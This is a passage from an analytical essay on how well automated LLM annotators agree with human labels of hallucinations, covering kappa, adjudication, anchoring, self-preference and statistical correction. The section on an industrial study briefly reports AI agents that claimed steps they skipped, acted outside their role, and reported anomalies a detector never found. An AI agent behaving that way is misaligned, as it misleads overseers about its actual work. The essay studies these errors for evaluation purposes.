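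These numbers warrant caution. GPT-5 Mini decided whether the reasons matched, and it was also one of the three models under test. For one of the two datasets, the "clinician" verdicts came from GPT-4.1, which applied criteria that clinicians had written. The models could barely tell complete answers from incomplete ones (AUC 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance), so many of the shared verdicts must have been coincidences. Clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

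Two annotators can give the same label for different reasons. I expect this to happen less with hallucination labels, at least when the annotator labels one claim at a time. A claim that a film had four Oscar nominations leaves little room to object to something else, whereas a missing warning could be any of dozens of things. The problem is more likely with labels on whole answers, because two annotators who both mark a long biography as hallucinated may have different sentences in mind.

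### Correlation and agreement

According to Han and colleagues, researchers have mostly validated automated annotators by correlation, which measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. A correlation of 1 means the scores, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line.

Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the correlation. Suppose people give six answers a score of 1 and four answers a score of 0.5, and an automated annotator gives them 0.5 and 0 respectively. The annotator's scores correlate perfectly with the human scores but never match them, and its kappa is about −0.32. Its scores would also give an average accuracy of 30% instead of 80%. Han and colleagues describe a milder hypothetical case, in which an annotator scores 0.3 too low and has a correlation of 0.95 and a kappa of 0.45.

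The benchmark has two steps. People and models both compared an answer with a reference answer and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. Each model did this twice, with the texts in a different order, and its two scores were averaged. In the first step, 36 of the 54 models reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. The second step added each model to the group of three experts and compared its kappas with theirs. Twenty-seven models passed this step, with an average kappa no more than one standard deviation below the experts'.

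Nine models had a high correlation but still fell short of human agreement, and Han and colleagues conclude that correlation alone is not enough. The logic is sound, but their results illustrate it weakly. All 27 models that passed have a correlation of at least 0.826, and the nine that failed have 0.823 or less, so raising the first threshold from 0.80 to 0.825 would have picked out the same 27 models without any kappas. Apparently none of the better models was consistently harsh or lenient enough for the two measures to give different results. A developer can't know that in advance, though, and calculating kappa needs no more labelling once people have labelled the sample.

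A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters had a kappa of 0.749, ahead of GPT-4o at 0.728 and the chat version of GPT-5 at 0.720. Llama 3.1 did no better with 405 billion parameters (0.790) than with 70 billion (0.798). At the low end, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.005, which is about the same as guessing. General ability evidently matters up to a point, but beyond that it's hard to predict how well a model will annotate from its size or release date.

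Han and colleagues call four models "super-consistent" because they agree with the experts more than the experts agree with each other. The models' kappas range from 0.804 to 0.813, compared with an average of 0.801 among the experts. With 1,994 answers, differences this small may be due to chance. Han and colleagues suggest that the models either find the right answer more reliably than individual people do or ignore subtleties over which people reasonably differ.

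### Does a reference answer make the difference?

GPT-4's 97% on images is the highest figure in the table, but GPT-4 never saw the images. Kogilathota and colleagues gave it only the question, the correct answer and the answer to be labelled. Two-thirds of the questions in their collection have yes-or-no answers, so GPT-4 often only had to notice that one answer was "yes" and the other "no". The result supports using GPT-4 to label a benchmark that comes with an answer key, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 can spot a false description of a picture.

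Hallucinations were also fairly rare, averaging about 11% of answers across the study's eight models. If the 200 audited answers had the same share, an annotator that flagged nothing would have agreed with the experts 89% of the time. Agreement of 97% would still be good, with a kappa of about 0.85 if GPT-4 flagged as many answers as the experts did.

Alansari and colleagues also gave GPT-4o reference answers, along with rules for several borderline cases. For example, an answer such as "I don't know" always counts as correct, and a partly correct answer with one clear factual error counts as a hallucination. The human expert, who saw the question, the reference answer and the model's answer but not GPT-4o's label, agreed with GPT-4o on 164 of the 180 items (91%). GPT-4o had labelled half of the items as hallucinations, so an annotator who gave every item the same label would have agreed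 with it only 50% of the time.

Automated annotators do not always do well when they are given the right answer. In the industrial study, the annotator's prompt includes an expected answer, but its kappa is the lowest in the table apart from those of the weakest models in *Judge's Verdict*.

Each record in that study lists the steps a team of AI agents took to complete a task, giving the agent's reasoning, action and result for each one. In one task, the agents had to look for anomalies in the water flow of a cooling unit called Chiller 6. The anomaly detector returned nothing, but the agent that wrote the final answer reported finding anomalies.

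A person spent 8 to 12 minutes on each record. The totals that Badave and colleagues report are enough to reconstruct the full comparison:

| | Reviewer: hallucination | Reviewer: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator: hallucination | 141 | 36 | 177 |
| Annotator: none | 12 | 35 | 47 |
| Total | 153 | 71 | 224 |

The annotator's recall is 92.2% and its precision is 79.7%, but it flagged 36 of the 71 records without hallucinations, a false positive rate of 51%. It agreed with the human labels on 78.6% of records. Hallucinations were so common that flagging every record would have produced 68.3% agreement. Kappa, which takes this into account, is only 0.456.

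Even that level of agreement may be overstated. Badave and colleagues describe the human review as blind, but each reviewer's file included the automated annotator's verdict, with an instruction to ignore it at first. Any reviewer who looked at the verdict early would probably have agreed with it more often.

The expected answer was of limited use because it describes the result agents should reach, while many of the errors are in the steps they took. An agent can skip a required check and still reach the right result. The expected answer also can't correct the annotator's tendency to label harmless repetition as hallucination, or to say an agent invented facts when a tool had merely failed.

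In the video study, by contrast, annotators received the video's transcript, title, description and upload date, but no reference answer. Their agreement with people ranged from 80% to 95%, depending on the model and the person. So an annotator doesn't need a reference answer if it has a text that settles the question. The 84% agreement on entity spans, where Claude had to find its own evidence on the web, is at the lower end of that range.

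VeriFact provides the most direct test of how the amount of evidence affects agreement, because Chung and colleagues varied only that. With the settings that did best on model-written claims, agreement was 70.9% when the system retrieved 5 facts per claim, 77.3% with 10, 85.3% with 25 and 88.8% with 50. If it had been evaluated only with 5 facts, the same Llama model would have looked like a poor annotator. Chung and colleagues stopped at 50 because of hardware limits, while agreement was still rising.

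When DeLucia and colleagues gave their models the criteria that clinicians had written for each question, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. However, GPT-4.1 had used the same criteria to produce the verdicts the models were scored against, so the models were partly reproducing its procedure. The researchers rightly left those results out of their conclusions.

### Naming the type of error

An automated annotator that must also classify the type of hallucination has more ways to disagree with a person. VeriFact tended to label the statements it rejected "not supported", while clinicians more often chose "not addressed". Merging the two labels raises its agreement with the clinicians on clinician-written text from 64.9% to 79.2% for claims and from 66.8% to 78.5% for sentences. On model-written text, where there was less to reject, merging them adds half a percentage point or less.

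Merging labels can never lower percentage agreement, but a rise of 14 points means that VeriFact and the clinicians often agreed that the notes didn't support a claim and disagreed only about whether the notes contradicted it or didn't mention it. That distinction can matter to a doctor, who might delete a contradicted statement but keep an unmentioned one because it could be new information about the patient. It matters less for counting hallucinations in a summary that a model wrote entirely from the notes.

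The industrial annotator had to choose among five types, and could name more than one.

| Type | What the agent did | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Skipped a required step or claimed to have done it | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Factual | Stated something that the data contradicts | 67.6% | 76.9% |
| Scope | Acted outside its role | 78.0% | 66.7% |
| Logical | Drew a conclusion that doesn't follow | 40.0% | 19.0% |
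| Referential | Referred to an earlier result that doesn't exist | 30.0% | 17.6% |

The last two rows rest on only 21 and 17 human-labelled cases, but the drop is too large to be due to chance. Badave and colleagues suggest that a false number or a missing step leaves a visible trace, whereas readers can find a logical or referential error only by comparing steps.

The annotator and the reviewer both found a hallucination in 141 of the 224 records, and they named the same set of types in 82 of those. They agreed on whether a hallucination was present in 78.6% of all records, but this falls to 52% (117 records) if the types must also match.

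Some of the mismatch may come from the annotator's instructions. The paper defines a scope error as an agent acting outside its role, but the annotator's prompt defines it as answering a different question or changing the target of the task. The prompt also describes referential errors as references to things that don't exist, without mentioning earlier steps. Even a capable annotator will not reliably match a reviewer who uses different definitions.

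Still, the need to name hallucination types can't explain this study's low kappa of 0.456, which measures agreement only on whether a record contains any hallucination.

### When people disagree with each other

The two annotators in the video study worked from the same instructions, and Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello compared three models with each of them. GPT-5.2 agreed with annotator 2 on 94.1% of claims and with annotator 1 on 82.4%. The other two models also agreed less often with annotator 1, by 5 and 10 percentage points.

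The two annotators labelled mostly different claims, so annotator 1 may have had a harder set. But GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that annotator 1 accepted, and Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello attribute this to the model's stricter view of what counts as an overstatement. The annotators agreed on 43 of the 49 claims they both labelled. With so few claims, their true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 76% to 94%, which covers nearly the whole range of the models' scores. A study with only annotator 2 would have reported considerably better results for the same models.

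Gemini 3 Flash missed none of the 46 unsupported claims that annotator 2 identified, which suggests perfect recall, but the way the claims were sampled inflates this result. The sample contained roughly equal numbers of claims that Gemini 3 Flash had flagged and claims it had passed. In the full audit of 11,943 claims, the three models flagged between 3.7% and 18.7%, so the sample heavily under-represented passed claims, which are the only ones where a miss can occur.

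Suppose an annotator flags 500 of 10,000 claims and is right about 450 of them. If 2% of the 9,500 claims it passed are unsupported, it has missed 190, and its recall is 70%. At that rate, a sample of 50 passed claims could easily contain no misses, as happened here. Balanced samples estimate precision efficiently, but recall calculated from them needs reweighting to the proportions in the full set.

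In these studies, automated annotators did best where people agreed most. On the image questions, the experts had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89, and GPT-4 matched their consensus 97% of the time. In *Judge's Verdict*, the experts' average kappa was 0.80, and the best models reached about the same level. Both the clinicians and VeriFact had difficulty with the hospital narratives written by clinicians.

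This pattern fits more of the results than the other two, but not all of them. Clinicians agreed less often on whole sentences from the model's summaries than on single claims, presumably because a sentence can be partly right but must get a single label. VeriFact, however, did better on sentences than on claims. Chung and colleagues point out that when the system judged sentences, it also retrieved whole sentences as evidence, which hold roughly 2.2 times as much information as the same number of claims. The extra evidence may have outweighed the difficulty of giving a whole sentence one label.

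Agreement among people does not improve an automated annotator by itself. It is more likely that complete evidence and clear rules help both people and models. The image study had an answer key, a two-way choice and experts who agreed, so it is unclear which of these produced the 97%. The hospital study offers a cleaner comparison because the system, the patients and the group of clinicians stayed the same while the author of the text changed. Agreement among clinicians on claims fell 15 points, from 88.5% to 73.3%. VeriFact's agreement with them fell 24 points, from 88.8% to 64.9%, but only 10 points, from 89.3% to 79.2%, when "not supported" and "not addressed" were treated as one label.

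The industrial study had only one reviewer per record, so its kappa of 0.456 can't be compared with agreement between human reviewers. The low kappa could mean that the automated annotator is poor, or that two engineers reading the same records would have disagreed almost as often. Having a second person review even 50 of the records would have taken about eight hours and helped to show which explanation is right.

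## Who is right when annotator and human disagree

Agreement with people measures an automated annotator's reliability only if the people are right. Most studies count every disagreement as the annotator's mistake, so an annotator that catches an error people overlooked is marked wrong. Finding out who was right requires adjudication, in which someone judges the disputed items again. The outcome depends on who adjudicates and what they can see.

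### OpenAI's grader for GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, covers an automated annotator, or grader, that used the web to find major and minor factual errors in answers to typical ChatGPT prompts. To validate the grader, people independently judged claims it had extracted and agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader "tends to correctly identify more factual errors than humans", which gave the company confidence in using it.

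The grader could be very accurate despite the low agreement, if people made most of the mistakes. Suppose people and the grader each give 1,000 claims one of two labels, agree on 750, and are right whenever they agree. If the grader is right on 150 of the 250 disputed claims, its accuracy is 90% and the people's is 85%. If it is right on 225, the figures are 97.5% and 77.5%. OpenAI's description fits both cases because it doesn't give the number of disputed claims the grader got right.

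OpenAI also doesn't report how many claims people checked, who reviewed the disagreements, or whether the reviewers could see the grader's evidence. It doesn't report the mix of labels either, so nobody outside the company can calculate kappa, recall or the false positive rate.

The review couldn't catch some errors. If people and the grader relied on the same mistaken web page, they agreed, and nobody looked at the claim again. People also judged only the claims that the grader had extracted, so they couldn't catch errors in claims it had left out. Such omissions can matter a lot. In the test with planted errors, the entity pipeline missed 175, and it had never picked out any of them for checking.

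OpenAI built the grader, judged the cases where it disagreed with people, and used it to report that gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, had a hallucination rate 65% lower than that of its predecessor, o3. Its review of these disagreements may well have been fair, but outsiders can't verify that.

OpenAI used o3 to grade answers to public prompts from LongFact and FActScore. o3 first lists every factual claim in an answer that is relevant to the prompt. OpenAI groups the claims into batches of ten and gives each batch to a separate copy of o3, along with the prompt and the full answer, so that the copy can tell what a phrase like "the film" refers to. The copy then searches the web and marks each claim true, false or unsure.

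The 75% agreement doesn't apply to this procedure, and OpenAI reports no human check of it alongside the results. By o3's labels, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, with or without web browsing.

The two models were much closer on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking gave a wrong answer 40% of the time and o3 46%. This gap doesn't support a fivefold improvement, but it doesn't prove the o3 grader wrong either, because each SimpleQA question has one particular fact as its answer, whereas a model writing a biography can leave out whatever it is unsure of.

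### Re-judging disputed labels

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) published their adjudication in enough detail for others to examine it. They used two older datasets of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. People had labelled 51.9% of the 235 summaries in QAGS-C and 18.4% of the 1,600 in SummEval as hallucinated.

GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash read each article and summary. Each model wrote a reason for its verdict and quoted the first unsupported words it found, or wrote "none". If either model disagreed with the original label, the summary went to adjudication. This produced 41 disputes in QAGS-C and 242 in SummEval. Two of the researchers re-judged all the QAGS-C disputes and the first 100 from SummEval.

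The table shows how often they overturned the original label. The counts follow from the percentages that Atasoy and colleagues report.

| How the models differed from the original label | QAGS-C | SummEval sample |
|---|---|---|
| Both flagged a summary that people had passed | 9 of 10 | 34 of 34 |
| Only Gemini flagged it | 6 of 6 | 20 of 25 |
| Only GPT-5 Mini flagged it | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Both passed a summary that people had flagged | 6 of 11 | 21 of 29 |
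| Only Gemini passed it | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Only GPT-5 Mini passed it | 0 of 11 | 1 of 8 |
| All disputes | 22 of 41 | 78 of 100 |

With the new labels, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 86.0% to 90.2%, and Gemini's rose from 87.7% to 96.2%.

For SummEval, Atasoy and colleagues assume that the other 142 disputes would have turned out like the 100 they judged. They estimate that accuracy rises from 88.7% to 91.0% for GPT-5 Mini and from 86.9% to 90.7% for Gemini. These estimates can't be right, because the same table shows that both models match the new label on 92.4% of summaries, so each model's accuracy must be at least 92.4%. Applying the adjudicators' decisions to all 242 disputes gives about 94.5% for GPT-5 Mini and 97% for Gemini.

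However, this design is likely to raise the models' measured accuracy whoever adjudicates, because the adjudicators re-judged only summaries where at least one model disagreed with the original label. If a coin toss had decided the 41 disputes in QAGS-C, each model would have won about half of them and scored about 91%. With the real adjudicators, GPT-5 Mini scored slightly below that and Gemini scored clearly above it, so Gemini's improvement is stronger evidence that some original labels were wrong.

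### Whether the models swayed the adjudicators

The adjudicators saw the original label and both models' verdicts, reasons and quotations before they decided. They first worked separately, agreeing on 87.8% of the QAGS-C disputes and 83% of the SummEval ones, and then discussed the rest. If they still disagreed, the label was decided by a vote that counted the original label, the two models' labels and the adjudicators' own two.

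In such a vote, the adjudicators cancel each other out, so the original label and the two models decide the result. Whenever both models disagree with the original label, their label becomes the final one. This could have affected at most 5 summaries in QAGS-C and 17 in the SummEval sample, and probably fewer, because discussion resolved some of them.

Persuasion could have affected many more of the adjudicators' decisions. Across both datasets, the adjudicators accepted 72 of the 78 objections in which a model flagged a summary that people had passed, but only 28 of the 63 in which a model passed a summary that people had flagged. Only a model that flags a summary can point to particular words and explain what is wrong with them. The difference in acceptance could mean that the models found real errors, or that specific accusations are persuasive.

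The adjudicators rejected GPT-5 Mini's verdict in 18 of the 22 cases where it stood alone. In all 18, GPT-5 Mini had passed the summary, while Gemini and the original label had flagged it. These cases also fit the persuasion explanation, so they don't establish that the adjudicators judged independently.

Adjudicators may be less easily persuaded here than in the experiments where people researched law and surgery, because the articles average under 400 words and the summaries about 50 to 60. An adjudicator told that a phrase has no support can check the article in a minute or two, without specialist knowledge. Many of the original labels were probably wrong, but the exact share is uncertain. The adjudicators also co-wrote the paper and had no earlier experience of this kind of labelling.

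A better design would have people label the disputed summaries before seeing any model's output, with undisputed summaries mixed in so that they can't assume something is wrong. Showing them the models' reasons afterwards would reveal how many change their minds. Including a few persuasive reasons for wrong verdicts would show how often people switch from a correct label to a wrong one.

### Wrong labels and different standards

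An overturned label isn't always a mistake. Three experts scored each SummEval summary from 1 to 5 for consistency with its article. TRUE, a project that converted several datasets to a common format, counted a summary as consistent only if all three experts gave it a 5, so a single 4 made it "hallucinated". When Atasoy and colleagues' adjudicators cleared 22 of these summaries, they may have been disagreeing with TRUE's strict rule more than with the experts.

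The opposite cases are harder to explain that way. The adjudicators found hallucinations in 56 summaries that all three experts had given full marks. Either the experts overlooked something or they tolerated small departures from the article that the adjudicators didn't. The adjudicators worked from their own ideas of what a hallucination is, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

Atasoy and colleagues relate their results to earlier work. Nahum and colleagues showed in 2025 that language models can detect likely label errors in benchmarks, and that human relabelling of those items can substantially change the results. Barbara Plank argued in 2022 that differences between human labels often reflect natural variation, which researchers should model instead of suppressing. If she is right about a given summary, adjudication replaces one defensible label with another, and the automated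 annotator's score depends on which one the researchers keep.

Publishing the written standard with the labels would help, as would keeping each expert's individual scores. SummEval's converted labels don't show whether one expert or all three had doubts.

### Anchoring on a machine's draft

Seeing a model's answer can also bias labels before any dispute arises. People who start from a suggested answer tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Gu and colleagues report that ANAH's human annotators tended to leave GPT-4's drafts unchanged.

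ROUGE-L scores how closely two texts match by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order. GPT-4's annotations scored 86.3 against the final human-corrected text, and those of the last ANAH-v2 annotator scored 69.4, even though the ANAH-v2 annotator chose the right label slightly more often. Gu and colleagues attribute GPT-4's higher score to the fact that the humans were correcting drafts written by GPT-4, and they prefer to compare annotators by label accuracy.

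But anchoring can affect labels too. Suppose GPT-4's draft label is right 80% of the time, and people accept 35% of the drafts without checking and correctly judge the rest. GPT-4 would then appear to be right on 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.80 = 87% of sentences, the same as its actual agreement with the human labels. Nobody knows how many drafts the annotators accepted unchecked, so this example shows only that a modest amount of anchoring could inflate the figure by several points.

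This favours GPT-4 on the ANAH test set, so ANAH-v2's small lead over it may be an underestimate. But the ANAH-v2 annotator learned from labels that began as GPT-4's drafts, so it may have picked up some of GPT-4's mistakes, which the test set would also count as correct. Measuring how good either annotator is would require labels from people who never saw a draft.

Gu and colleagues tried to avoid the anchoring by having another model judge whether the source document supported the passages each annotator copied out. The last ANAH-v2 annotator scored 86.36% and GPT-4 scored 84.39%. Both scores match whole numbers of sentences out of 660, the size of the accuracy test. If this test used the same sentences, the difference is 13 sentences and could be due to chance. The check also covers only the passages, not the labels. The judge, InternLM2-7B-Chat, is from the same model family as the ANAH-v2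 annotator, so it might have favoured that annotator's output.

Having people label a random sample without seeing drafts would give a cheap estimate of anchoring. If GPT-4 matched those labels 80% of the time and the corrected drafts 87% of the time, the drafts would account for the seven-point gap. Some of that gap could come from better labelling rather than anchoring, though, because a good draft also helps people avoid mistakes.

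### Errors that the annotator shares with the model

An automated annotator can miss a hallucination because it learned the same error as the model that wrote it. Language models are trained on much of the same text, so if a misattributed quotation appears on thousands of web pages, one model may repeat it and another may label it correct. Search helps only if it finds a page that corrects the mistake.

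The disputes in QAGS-C and SummEval give a rough measure of how often two models from different companies make the same errors. By the re-judged labels, GPT-5 Mini was wrong on 23 of the 235 QAGS-C summaries and Gemini on 9. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about one summary (23 × 9 / 235 = 0.9), but both were wrong on six. Both were also wrong on eight summaries in the SummEval sample.

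In 13 of these 14 cases, both models passed a summary that the adjudicators labelled hallucinated. Requiring the two models to agree before accepting a summary would have caught none of them. The models probably overlap partly because some errors are hard for anyone to see, and partly because both ran with little or no reasoning. But 14 is a minimum, since nobody re-judged the summaries that both models and the original annotators had passed.

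Self-preference is a different problem, in which an annotator judges its own output, or similar output, more leniently. It is easy to confuse with a difference in how hard the hallucinations are to find. Suppose model A misses 20% of the hallucinations in its own answers and 10% of those in model B's. If B also misses 20% in A's answers and 10% in its own, A's hallucinations are harder to find. If B misses only 10% in A's answers, A probably favours itself. This test requires human labels for both sets of answers, and OpenAI reports no such comparison in the hallucination sections of its system cards.

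Some studies have used a model to check its own writing. VeriFact's Llama model labelled hospital summaries that the same model had written, and o3 graded its own answers in the GPT-5 tests. If o3 missed more errors in its own answers than in GPT-5's, OpenAI's comparison understated GPT-5's improvement over o3. The danger is greater when a company's grader compares the company's models with a rival's, because the same bias would then favour the company.

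*FACTS Grounding*, a Google DeepMind benchmark from December 2024, checks long answers against a supplied document. To limit self-preference, it averages the scores of three judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If each judge gave its own company's answers three extra points, averaging would reduce the bonus to one point. Models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would all get that point, so their order would not change, but models from other companies would lose one point relative to them. Averaging also can't remove an error that all three judges make.

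An error-prone grader can also understate a new model's improvement. Suppose a grader has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% on every model it labels. If 10% of an old model's claims are false and 3.5% of a new model's are, the real reduction is 65%. The grader would report rates of 13.5% and 8.0%, a reduction of only 41%, because its false alarms add a similar amount to both. It would exaggerate the improvement only if its error rates differed between the two models, for example if it missed more of the new model's hallucinations. Overall agreement with people doesn't show whether the error rates differ, so a validation study should report agreement separately for each model.

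### Validation in later system cards

OpenAI's system cards from 2026 contain less about human validation than the GPT-5 card. The last column of the table covers the sections with the hallucination results.

| Model | Date | Answers checked | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Typical ChatGPT prompts | 75% agreement |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | LongFact and *FActScore* prompts, graded by o3 | None reported |
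| GPT-5.5 Instant | May 2026 | Factual, user-flagged and high-stakes prompts | None reported |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | User-flagged conversations | None reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | User-flagged conversations | None reported |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a grader with web access that counts both false claims and answers with at least one false claim. One of the prompt sets consists of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. Untrained people are least able to check a grader on these subjects, so the 75% agreement from 2025 is a poor guide to the grader's accuracy there.

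OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) evaluates the model on conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged factual errors. It reports that Astra makes substantially fewer errors overall than GPT-5.6 Sol and is significantly less likely to repeat the errors that users flagged. The card's section on this evaluation doesn't describe the grader or give the number of conversations.

Starting from users' reports adds human judgement that is independent of the grader. It also makes the second measure easier to label, because the grader has a specific error to look for. But users can report only the errors they notice, so a plausible falsehood that both users and the grader miss never enters the test. Users can also flag true statements, and if nobody checks their reports, a model that repeats those statements gets a worse score.

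Choosing prompts on which older models failed can also favour newer ones. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, made this point about an earlier OpenAI model, which he expected to gain a small advantage. Two equally good models might each make errors on 10% of prompts, but not always on the same ones. On the prompts where the older model failed, it might fail again 70% of the time and the newer one 40%. The comparison between Astra and Sol is fair in this respect if all the flagged conversations came from models older than Sol, but OpenAI specifies only that they came from "prior models".

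OpenAI acknowledges a weak grader in one case. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it simulated ChatGPT conversations and had a model check them for several kinds of misbehaviour, including fabricated facts. It plays down the increases it found, partly because fabricated facts were very rare and partly because the judge for that category "is known to have lower precision". But low precision alone doesn't explain an increase, because a judge with a constant false positive rate would raise nearly the same number of false alarms for both models. Reading a hundred flagged answers from each model would show whether the increase was real.

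Such figures can be unstable, as Astra's launch showed. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark" but doesn't explain the test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found from archived copies of the post that the scores dropped to 2% and 9.4% within hours and had returned to their original values by the next day.

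A spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. A few points is a large margin for a rate of 4.2%. Astra's rate was 66% lower than Sol's by one pair of figures and 79% lower by the other. Both models' rates fell by between two and three points, roughly as they would if OpenAI had changed a setting to make the grader less prone to false alarms. Other changes could have had the same effect, and OpenAI didn't say which one it made. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the system card gave "barely any details" about the benchmark, not even the number of test items.

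Anthropic appears to rely more on short questions. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's factual tests include a set called 100Q-Hard, on which the model was correct 60.1% of the time and unsure 12.9% of the time, leaving about 27% of answers wrong. When a question has one known answer, the grader only has to compare two short texts, as GPT-4 did in the image study. But short questions can't show how many false details a model would add to a page-long answer, where the grader has to find and judge the claims itself.

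## How many human labels are still needed

An automated annotator can agree with people most of the time and still misstate how often a model hallucinates. In the planted-error test from *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, the pipeline caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. If it labelled 1,000 entities from a model that gets 5% of them wrong, at those rates it would flag about 40 of the 50 hallucinations and 150 of the 950 correct entities. The reported hallucination rate would be 19%, nearly four times the true rate, and only 21% of the flags would be right.

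Natural errors may be harder to catch than planted ones, so the two rates serve only as an illustration here.

| True rate | Reported rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | 69% |
| 5% | 19% | 21% |
| 1% | 16% | 5% |

The automated annotator labels some correct items as hallucinations. A better model produces more correct items, so these errors matter more as models improve. Even if a model never hallucinated, the annotator would label 15.8% of its items as hallucinations.

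### Working back to the true rate

Anyone who knows an annotator's recall *r* and false positive rate *f* can undo the distortion. If θ is the true hallucination rate, the reported rate *p* consists of the hallucinations that the annotator catches plus its false alarms:

*p* = *r*θ + *f*(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

With the rates above, a reported 20% becomes (0.200 − 0.158) / (0.806 − 0.158), or 6.5%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

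The denominator, *r* − *f*, is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect annotator and 0 for one that flags correct and hallucinated items at the same rate, which makes correction impossible. Dividing by J magnifies any error in the numerator, so the correction depends on accurate estimates of both *r* and *f*.

The false positive rate matters most when hallucinations are rare. If the false positive rate were 12% instead of 15.8%, a reported 20% would correspond to a true rate of 11.7%. At 18%, the true rate would be 3.2%, and at 20%, zero. Recall makes much less difference, since raising it from 70% to 90% lowers the corrected rate only from 7.7% to 5.7%.

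### How far a small audit goes

The pipeline's 84% agreement with one person on 50 spans is little help in working out how many human labels are still needed. The 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 71% to 92%, and agreement can't be used in the formula because it doesn't distinguish missed hallucinations from false alarms.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that an annotator can agree with the truth on most items and still rank models in the wrong order. With 84% agreement, the reported hallucination rate could be 16 points too high if every mistake is a false alarm, or 16 points too low if every mistake is a miss and hallucinations are common enough. Two models would have to differ by more than 32 points for agreement alone to guarantee the right order. Leading models often differ by only a few points, and Dorner and colleagues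 calculate that guaranteeing their order from agreement alone would take agreement above 99% for each model.

Measuring recall and the false positive rate directly takes a calibration set, meaning items that both people and the annotator have labelled. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from this set. Written for hallucinations, the variance behind it is approximately

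Var(θ) = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* + (1 − θ)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + θ² *r*(1 − *r*)/*m*₁] / (*r* − *f*)²

Here *N* is the number of automated labels, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of correct and hallucinated items in the calibration set. Automated labels are cheap, so *N* can be large enough to make the first term negligible, but the other two terms shrink only when people label more calibration items.

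If the reported rate is again 20% and the calibration set has 100 correct and 100 hallucinated entities, the corrected rate is 6.5%, plus or minus 10 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 17%. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then choosing the mix that narrows the interval most. Here the best mix of 200 entities is about 186 correct and 14 hallucinated, which reduces the margin to 7.8 points. A random sample would have almost the same mix, since 6.5% of 200 is 13.

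But if people have labelled 200 random entities, they can count the hallucinations themselves, which gives a margin of 3.4 points without the annotator. Lee and colleagues find conditions under which their correction beats human labels alone, but an annotator with these error rates doesn't meet them at any hallucination rate.

### Reusing a calibration set

The correction becomes more attractive if developers can reuse one human-labelled calibration set for many models. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased when the share of hallucinations changes, provided that recall and the false positive rate stay the same. This assumption is the weak point, because a new model may, for example, invent more plausible names or write about more obscure subjects on which searches find less.

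Suppose two models both hallucinate 5% of their entities, but the annotator's false positive rate is 15.8% on the first model's answers and 12% on the second's. The annotator reports hallucination rates of 19.0% and 15.4%. Correcting both with the first model's calibration set gives 5% for the first and slightly less than zero for the second, so a developer would wrongly conclude that the second model had stopped hallucinating.

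Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, and Mistral Large judged their answers. Youden's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. One of the biology comparisons that used a shared calibration set confidently ranked the wrong model higher. In Fiedler's simulations, when J differed enough between models, the shared correction was worse than no correction.

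Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with a confidence interval, before sharing a calibration set across models. This is sound advice, but it requires human labels for each model, which reduces the saving. A confidence interval for the difference in J that includes zero doesn't show that models can share a set, since a small sample can easily miss a difference that matters.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses constrained maximum likelihood to include the judge's error rates in the estimate, and lets those rates vary across kinds of output. This helps when a judge is, for example, reliable on dates but poor on citations. People still have to label outputs of each kind.

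### Prediction-powered inference

A different approach uses the human sample to measure the annotator's net error on the very answers in question. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a large number *N* of automated labels with a small random sample of *n* items that people label as well. Let *a* be the automated label and *h* the human label, each 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

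θ_PPI = (1/*N*) Σ *a*ᵢ + (1/*n*) Σ (*h*ⱼ − *a*ⱼ)

The first term is the rate the annotator reports on the large set. The second is the average difference between the human and automated labels in the small sample.

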